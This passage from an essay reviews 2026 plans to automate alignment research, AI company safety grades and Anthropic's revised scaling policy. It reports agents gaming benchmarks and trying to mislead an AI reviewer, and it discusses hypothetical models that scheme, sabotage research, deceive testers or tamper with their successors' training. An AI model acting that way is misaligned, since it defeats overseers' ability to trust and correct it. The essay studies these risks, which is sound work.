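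The score was the geometric mean of the results on three to five benchmarks. A geometric mean multiplies results instead of adding them, so a method that closed half the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero. The researchers disqualified methods that damaged the model's general abilities, and the agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model.

The top method for each of the ten failures also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The improvements mostly persisted in simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour and on models up to 4.7 times as large. When agents optimised against only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over.

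Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to propose methods. Each had worked in the field for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They could spend up to eight hours on an idea, and they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours of work on average.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The people submitted an idea once and could not revise it after seeing a score, whereas the agents could try many times. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflated it. If all 150 methods really closed 40% of the gap and each measurement had a typical error of three points, the best would appear to close about 48%. Chen and colleagues add that researchers at leading companies, with more time and resources,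 might have had better ideas. They conclude that people should choose the benchmarks, let agents search for methods, and then refine what the agents find. The version on Anthropic's blog has a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

Another experiment came closer to what the plans need, a model aligning a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, against 72% for the model that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that audit, and the researchers did not measure any other failures.

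### Questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on research that no program can grade. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how developers can control them, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model credit, and a separate budget for GPUs. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

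The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed GPU servers and ran hundreds of experiments, while people only fixed a bug in the agent software, extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing. But the authors scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early ones, but the agents then dropped ideas after small, weak experiments and settled for less interesting ones.

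The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration but chose its approach after five hours. The other agent tried several detectors without success and then argued that no such detector could exist, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". Both agents left more than half of their credit unspent.

The agents consulted an AI reviewer throughout. It never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the flaws that the experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The reviewer's performance is mildly encouraging for plans that use AI critics to help people judge research. However, both papers were bad, so the results don't show whether the reviewer would have recognised a good one.

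Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The team repeated one of the two tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures. They plan to test newer models too, so these results may soon be out of date.

### OpenAI's research intern

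In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI said that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent labour for every workday of their own.

OpenAI's own figures show that the agents still needed human direction. Over the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, and no outsider has confirmed the numbers.

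The interventions don't contradict the claim, since OpenAI had defined the intern as working under direction. But an intern that needs correcting every few hours can work only as fast as people can correct it. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### Which kind of problem the charge is about

Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* sorts research into three kinds by how people can judge it, and alignment research includes all three. In "number-go-up" work, people check whether a measurement improved. In normal science, they rely on experiments, predictions and mathematics. In conceptual research, which includes much of philosophy and futurism, they can only think and argue about the answer.

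Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, are most worried about tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They compare such judgements to the nineteenth-century belief that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether. That mistake killed nobody, and physicists corrected it through experiments and a better theory, but people who mistakenly trust a dangerous AI may not get the chance to correct their mistake.

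Researchers can give many alignment problems a score by building a small imitation in which they know the answer. The weak-to-strong experiments do this by hiding the correct labels from the agents. Somebody must still judge whether the imitation resembles the real problem, and no score can settle that. The six difficulties divide roughly as follows:

| Difficulty | What researchers can score | What nobody can yet score |
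|---|---|---|
| First critical try | How well tests on one model predict the next model's behaviour | Whether the prediction will hold for the first system able to cause a catastrophe |
| Distributional shift | Results on benchmarks that played no part in training | Behaviour in situations too dangerous to create |
| Inner misalignment | Whether a method finds or removes a goal that researchers planted | Which goals an ordinary model has acquired |
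| Deceptive alignment | How many deliberately deceptive models a detector catches | Whether a model that became deceptive by accident would look the same |
| Mistaken raters | How well a strong model learns from a weak one's labels | Whether an answer is right when no person knows |
| Other developers | Very little | Whether rivals will adopt a safety method or keep an agreement |

Chen and colleagues measured deception by whether a small model says something it knows to be false when a user pressures it. Yudkowsky fears a system that tells the truth throughout testing because it recognises the test. An agent could score perfectly on the first problem without making any progress on the second. Most of the charge concerns problems in the right-hand column, where there is still very little evidence that AI systems can help.

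### Carlsmith's case for automation

Carlsmith wants AI systems that can safely do every part of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that building them should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. Anyone who thinks people could build an aligned superintelligence unaided should therefore agree that they could build these automated researchers, which would then make the remaining work much faster.

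His hope of solving the problems without a score depends on doing the others first. People have a good record of judging normal science, and much alignment research is normal science. AI systems could run huge numbers of experiments on overseeing other models, on detecting deception, and on how training on easy tasks affects behaviour on hard ones. People could use the results to decide how far to trust an AI on conceptual questions.

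People evaluating an AI's research would also have evidence about how the AI works. Carlsmith's example is a police investigator who believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and Bob probably couldn't invent one that good. A superintelligence could, so the same story from it would prove nothing. If people had good evidence that an AI was honestly trying to help, they could accept some research they couldn't fully check.

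Carlsmith names three conditions:

1. People must be able to evaluate the research well enough, including the parts that they can't test by experiment or check by formal methods.
2. The AIs must not be scheming against the research, or people must find a way to get good work out of them safely even if they are.
3. Developers must provide enough time, data, computing power and staff.

He thinks failure on any of these is plausible, but that people have a real chance. The two NeurIPS questions give some support for the first condition, because they were normal science and the experts easily recognised bad work. However, the agents couldn't yet do normal science well, and his argument depends on them doing a great deal of it.

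### Sabotage, unnoticed errors and speed

A misaligned AI researcher could deliberately do subtly bad work or hold back its best ideas. Carlsmith thinks that scheming might not arise in the systems needed for alignment research, or that people might detect and prevent it. He finds the remaining option, getting good research from an AI that is scheming, quite scary.

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents reran the same method hoping for a luckier score, but a few tried to mislead the AI that reviewed their proposals. None of the reported methods came from a cheating attempt. The researchers say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so the 2.4% rate is weak evidence about an AI that did try hard to hide its cheating.

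Bowkis and colleagues think that automating alignment research could fail even if the AIs aren't scheming. In the plan they examine, each generation of AI helps people judge whether the next is safe. Suppose each judgement has a 5% chance of being convincing and wrong. Over ten generations, the chance of at least one mistake is about 40%, and one may be enough to make the plan fail, because every later judgement relies partly on work by an AI that people wrongly trusted.

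They expect errors in AI research to be harder to find than human errors. AI systems make strange mistakes, such as naming a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the purpose of the test to the model being tested. They can also produce more papers than people have time to read properly. Ten papers might all seem to show that a new model is safe while relying on the same false assumption. If agents invent their own measures of alignment, a flaw in one measure will affect all the research that uses it.

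The remaining objection is that the same agents speed up the research that makes AI more dangerous. A reader of *Can we safely automate alignment research* wrote that capabilities research can ultimately be judged by revenue, and a company can recover from a failure and try again, whereas alignment research depends on fallible human judgement throughout. The reader thought capabilities research may be easier to automate, however much effort goes into alignment. Chen and colleagues have a similar worry. They could test hundreds of methods because each took half an hour to train, but serious failures may appear only when an agent works for days, so each experiment would take much longer.

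Leike had hoped that a company could respond by moving computing power to alignment. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the following week those models used 59.2% less computing power. Other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. OpenAI hasn't said how much went to alignment work, but it concludes that researchers will naturally find other uses for restricted computing power. It also says it can't assume safety research will keep pace. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the same weekend for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

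Kirgis and colleagues' results give some support to Carlsmith's hope that the same difficulties will slow capabilities research. But they point out that nobody knows how much AI progress depends on answering open questions and how much on improving scores on known measures. If it depends mostly on improving scores, agents could already do much of the work that makes models more capable, but only the easier part of the work that makes them safe.

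### When people could defer to AI

People can use AI systems as researchers without deferring to them. Carlsmith uses "hand-off" for the point at which people no longer play a meaningful part in checking the research. Before then, an AI could do all the research while people follow along and step in when they see a problem.

Bowkis and colleagues describe a programme in which people at first set the goals and assemble the safety argument while agents run experiments. Later, the agents propose new lines of research and write the safety argument, and people act more like a research funder that reviews the results. People hand over the main responsibility once the agents outperform them at every relevant task.

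That last condition is the hardest to check, because people are bad at judging work on some of the relevant tasks. Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap has the same difficulty, since it relies on tests of whether AIs are honest when they do work that people can't check. Bowkis and colleagues add that before people use a new AI as a researcher, they should also estimate whether they will be able to judge its work well enough to assess the next generation. A harmless AI could still fail this test if nobody can follow what it writes.

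### What would show that it works

A convincing test of whether AI systems can do alignment research would use questions that have no score but whose answers a few experts know. More progress on benchmarks would not answer this question. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using finished research that could not have been in a model's training data, and problems that specialists can judge but other people can't. They also suggest having some AIs hide errors in a collection of papers to see which errors reviewers miss.

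Suppose researchers combined these ideas. Agents would answer alignment questions taken from unpublished papers, and other agents would plant mistakes in some of the answers. Non-expert reviewers would use AI to help estimate how likely each answer was to be right, and the original researchers would then grade all the answers. The agents would need to be right about as often as good researchers. The reviewers would need to catch the planted mistakes without rejecting sound work, and answers they rated 95% likely to be right would need to be right about 95% of the time.

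The experiment would have to be large. To be 95% confident that reviewers miss fewer than one serious error in a hundred, researchers would need to see them catch about 300 such errors in a row. Kirgis and colleagues covered only two papers, partly because an expert needed days to grade each one.

Researchers would then repeat the experiment with stronger agents and the same reviewers. If the reviewers' accuracy fell as the gap widened, as it did in the oversight games that Engels and colleagues studied, researchers would know roughly where to stop trusting the agents' work. If accuracy held steady over several generations of agents, they would have good reason to rely on research slightly beyond what any expert can grade.

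## Outside grades for company plans, and whether commitments held

Most judgements of company plans so far have come from the companies themselves or from individual critics. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, compares the companies in its AI Safety Index. For the summer 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). They worked mostly from published policies, research and disclosures, and from the institute's survey of the companies. Four of the indicators make up a category called existential safety, which covers preparations for severe failures such as losing control of a system.

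### The grades

The table gives some of the grades from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), on the American scale from A+ to F.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks, summer 2026 | Existential safety, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | F |
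| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | F | F |

Existential safety was the weakest category across the industry, although the institute gave the companies credit for interpretability research, monitoring models' written reasoning and provisions about loss of control. The Independent reported that in the winter 2025 edition no company scored above a D in this category and five failed, so Anthropic and OpenAI have improved slightly. According to Tech Brew's *AI labs score poor marks in safety group’s latest report card* (2025), the institute said in winter 2025 that no company had a plan for safe superintelligence. Item 42 of *AGI Ruin* made nearly the same claim three and a half years earlier.

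Letter grades make small differences in score look large. OpenAI's overall score in 2026 was 2.28, 0.02 short of the C+ it had before, and Anthropic's 2.66 was 0.04 short of a B-. Not answering the survey may also have lowered some companies' scores. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer it, and they took the bottom four places. But Alibaba scored only 0.01 below Z.ai, which did answer, so not answering is unlikely to fully explain the low scores.

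eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* points out that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model behaves. The reviewers assessed what companies had prepared and disclosed, so a company with good documents but poor practices could get higher grades than it deserves. Still, the reviewers evidently weren't grading documents alone, since Google DeepMind has published the most careful plan of any company and got a lower grade for existential safety than Anthropic or OpenAI.

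A company with a bad grade might object that the institute is not neutral. In March 2023 the institute organised an open letter asking AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for six months, so it is unlikely to find many plans adequate. It also decides what the reviewers grade. These are fair reasons to give little weight to the difference between a C and a C+, but weaker reasons to dismiss the low marks for existential safety, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind have themselves written that they don't have a solution.

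### The 2022 list, four years on

Yudkowsky and Soares restated the charge for general readers in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In April 2026 another writer reviewed the 2022 list item by item to see how well it had held up. Much of the argument that followed was about whether four years of fairly gradual progress was evidence against Yudkowsky's views.

The writer thought they did. Companies already used AI models heavily in their own research, and capabilities had not jumped suddenly. Developers needed alignment methods to carry over only from each model to the next, a much smaller distributional shift than from GPT-3 to GPT-5.4, and they could repair the methods between models.

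One reader answered that danger might stay at zero until models reach some threshold of ability, and then climb. In the reader's example, a company finds one model after another fairly harmless. The next is only slightly more capable, but it deceives the testers until the company is using it internally, and then tampers with the training of its successors. If danger arrives this way, a run of harmless models is little evidence about the next one. The example doesn't show that such a threshold exists. The writer was right that its location matters a great deal, because it determines how much alignment research people can get out of models before reaching it.

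They also disagreed about item 8, in which Yudkowsky argues that an AI good at the tasks people want will easily become good at tasks they don't want. The writer thought this had turned out wrong in the way that matters. Companies spend billions of dollars training models in particular skills, and the models improve much faster in those skills than in others, so a company might get a good safety researcher that was bad at seizing power. A critic replied that companies can target only skills that are easy to score, mainly software engineering and AI research, and that a cautious person would have wanted those to improve last. Another reader thought the published results on automated safety research were stronger than those on capabilities. Both had a point, since the agents that did well on scored alignment problems had done badly on open questions.

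After objections, the writer decided to remove one passage because it attacked a weak version of Yudkowsky's claim that nobody knew how to make a system care about things in the world instead of its own sensory readings of them. The writer had found this argument irritating, somewhat like the complaint that language models only predict the next word.

One complaint was about MIRI's campaign for a halt. The reader thought governments were much more likely to agree to a halt if technical experts favoured it over trying hard at alignment. The reader also thought Greenblatt and Byrnes were now arguing the technical details better than MIRI was. This matters for Yudkowsky's side because it proposes a halt in response to the lack of an adequate plan.

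### What Anthropic had promised

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required the company to have matching safeguards in place if a model reached a certain ability, such as helping someone with a basic scientific education to make a biological weapon. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, and the strictest set it defined in detail was ASL-3.

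Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, describes what would happen if a model needed ASL-3 security and the company couldn't provide it:

1. Anthropic would look for temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as keeping the model's weights on an isolated network.
2. If it couldn't find any, it would delete the weights.
3. It would compare models still in training with the dangerous one. If one of them became as capable, it would pause that training until the security was ready.

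A footnote weakened these commitments. If another developer was about to cross one of the thresholds without equivalent protection and posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, on the grounds that this would add little to the danger. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

Anthropic had also loosened the rules before 2026. When people doubted the original policy, Evan Hubinger, who had moved to Anthropic, told them the company was committed to working out the conditions for halting beyond ASL-3 by the time it got there. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for each level before it built models at the level below. In May it put ASL-3 safeguards into use and revised the security standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic argued that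 the danger came from large numbers of users getting access to an unguarded model, and that the few employees able to steal one added little to it.

That may well be true, but changing a standard in the same month a company has to meet it looks bad. Some staff had believed that ASL-3 meant stopping even those insiders. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that this would have been unrealistic in the time available.

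### What replaced it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections as commitments but moved the most demanding measures, including security good enough to resist attacks by governments, to the recommendations. It aspires to these measures but writes that it can't commit to following them alone.

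Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations. Both involve what it calls a highly capable model, which for now means one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. The table compares the old and new rules for cases where the company's safeguards are not good enough.

| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Pause until the safeguards are ready | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead |
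| Every close rival has strong safeguards | Pause until the safeguards are ready | Delay until it matches the rivals |
| The race is close and a rival is careless | Pause, or use the footnote to lower the requirements | No commitment to delay |

A careless rival is the hardest case for a plan to handle, and Anthropic considered it likely enough to rewrite its policy for it. In that case the company must still explain its decision in a published risk report. If its argument depends heavily on what other companies are doing, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body the company consults on policy, must approve the report.

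Anthropic will decide which row applies, and it admits that it will often lack the information to be sure. It will count itself as leading only if it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have a comparable model, so when there is doubt it has no commitment to wait.

The new policy shows outsiders more of what the company is doing than the old one did. Anthropic has to publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade its own progress towards them, though it states that these goals are not hard commitments. Its risk reports must also cover some models that it uses only internally. For highly capable models, an outside reviewer with no financial interest in the company must examine the report if Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. This is a step towards the outside judges that Bowman wanted in 2024, though the reviewers can't block a release.

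### The argument for dropping the pledge

Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on what every developer does. If it paused while others went ahead, it wrote, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME, as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

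A rival being worse is not enough to support the argument. Suppose Anthropic's next system has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless rival's has a 10% chance, independently of each other. If Anthropic pauses, the total risk is 10%. If both go ahead, it is about 14.5%, because the rival builds its system either way. Going ahead lowers the total only if Anthropic's presence at the front cuts the rival's risk to about 5% or less, for instance through research the rival adopts or influence on governments.

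There is some evidence of such influence. Within months of the first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, count eleven other companies that have done so since. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now require something similar. But frameworks are much easier to copy than expensive safeguards, and rivals can also copy a company that weakens its promises. Williams and Freund worry that others will do so without adding the new reports.

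In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave two further reasons. Governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. It had expected that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. But its models passed most of the quick tests for biological danger, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, and it still couldn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the matter, partly because stronger models were available by the time it finished. Karnofsky expects this uncertainty to last a long time, and thinks a company that paused during it would mostly seem to be raising a false alarm.

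Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal that might have led others to act. If they are right, the rival's 10% would also fall when Anthropic paused, further weakening Anthropic's case for going ahead. Nobody had tested either prediction, because no company had paused under such a policy by then.

Karnofsky also says that the old rules had begun to do harm. He thinks the next level would have required protection from state-backed thieves, which no company could achieve in the roughly two years available without effectively stopping development, perhaps for years. Staff preparing for it had to choose between projects unlikely to succeed and small improvements that would never meet the standard. The company also had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could trigger a pause. Safety reports written under that pressure would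 have been less useful.

He helped METR develop the idea for these policies in 2023, when METR advised companies to include an escape clause for use if others raced ahead. He remembers the goals as getting companies to work urgently on safeguards, trying out rules that governments could adopt, and building agreement about the risks. He doesn't think a voluntary pause was ever the policies' main purpose, though he still thinks a unilateral pause might some day be the best way to sound the alarm.

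### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Karnofsky concedes that people could easily get the impression that the policy bound Anthropic to pause, and that the company is responsible for this. Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3 A Matter of Trust* (2026), concluding from what employees had said that Anthropic benefited from being trusted on this point and then broke its promise. When someone complained that the original policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Hubinger answered that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic can't have read it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

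The footnote is Anthropic's best defence, but it permitted less than the new policy does. Under the old rules, it applied only if a rival was about to cross a threshold unsafely. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic is now prepared to cross one first.

Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should hold the company to account for having made the promise. Williams and Freund were rather negative at first but came to a similar view. They decided that openly dropping the pledge was better than keeping it and using the escape clause later, which would have tempted the company to understate its own contribution to the risk. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

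Yudkowsky responded that he would have felt betrayed if he had ever trusted the policy at all. He said he had been right to call it empty, and asked people to revise their views accordingly and to judge his cynicism only by how things turn out.

He was right about the pause. Anthropic gave up the pledge before any model had tested it, and cited competition, a reason critics had predicted. But "empty" goes too far. Karnofsky says the old policy made many departments work together to block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and he doubts the work would otherwise have reached the same standard. Anthropic kept those protections. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but he also says he is unsure whether the work was worth the effort. The company did what the policy required while the burden was moderate, and changed the policy before the burden became severe.

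This failure differs from OpenAI's with the Superalignment team, which reportedly never got most of the computing power it was promised. Anthropic announced the change, kept the old versions available, and published a list of differences, so an outsider could see exactly what it had withdrawn, which nobody could do at OpenAI. The result under the sixth test is the same, however, because nothing outside the company could hold it to the plan. Williams and Freund suggest some easy remedies, such as promising a minimum number of staff or a minimum budget for the roadmap's goals, and requiring the board's approval before the company deploys any model above a certain level of ability.

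### Holding back without a rule

By July 2026 the policy had reached version 3.4, which still had an appendix of commitments related to competitors. But when Anthropic postponed training its next models from November to January, the reasons Amodei reportedly gave had little to do with competitors. OpenAI also paused some of its training that year.

Such delays count against the most cynical view, that a company never gives up anything for safety. Mowshowitz had promised to publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost. Two months probably isn't long enough to qualify, but a delay that ran well past January while rivals kept training would be a fair test. Anthropic's executives haven't said what level of alignment or security would be good enough, though, so outsiders can't tell whether they stopped waiting because the work was done or because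 a competitor had caught up.

Some heads of AI companies called for more time in 2026, but a company may want more time even if it has a good plan. In its new policy, Anthropic comes closer to conceding that no adequate plan exists. It writes that it can't yet say in detail which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold, or what measures would then make the model safe. Most of the plans depend on models that could largely automate AI research, and Anthropic writes that it can't guarantee safety on its own for such models. It thinks the best remedy would be for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether the arguments are good enough.

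Williams and Freund reply that if Anthropic believes this, it should be pushing harder for regulation than it has. Karnofsky had not expected sufficient regulation for some time. A company whose plan relies on outside rules it doesn't expect to get needs another plan for the years without them. For those years, Anthropic has committed to keep its existing protections, publish its risk assessment and decide for itself whether to continue.
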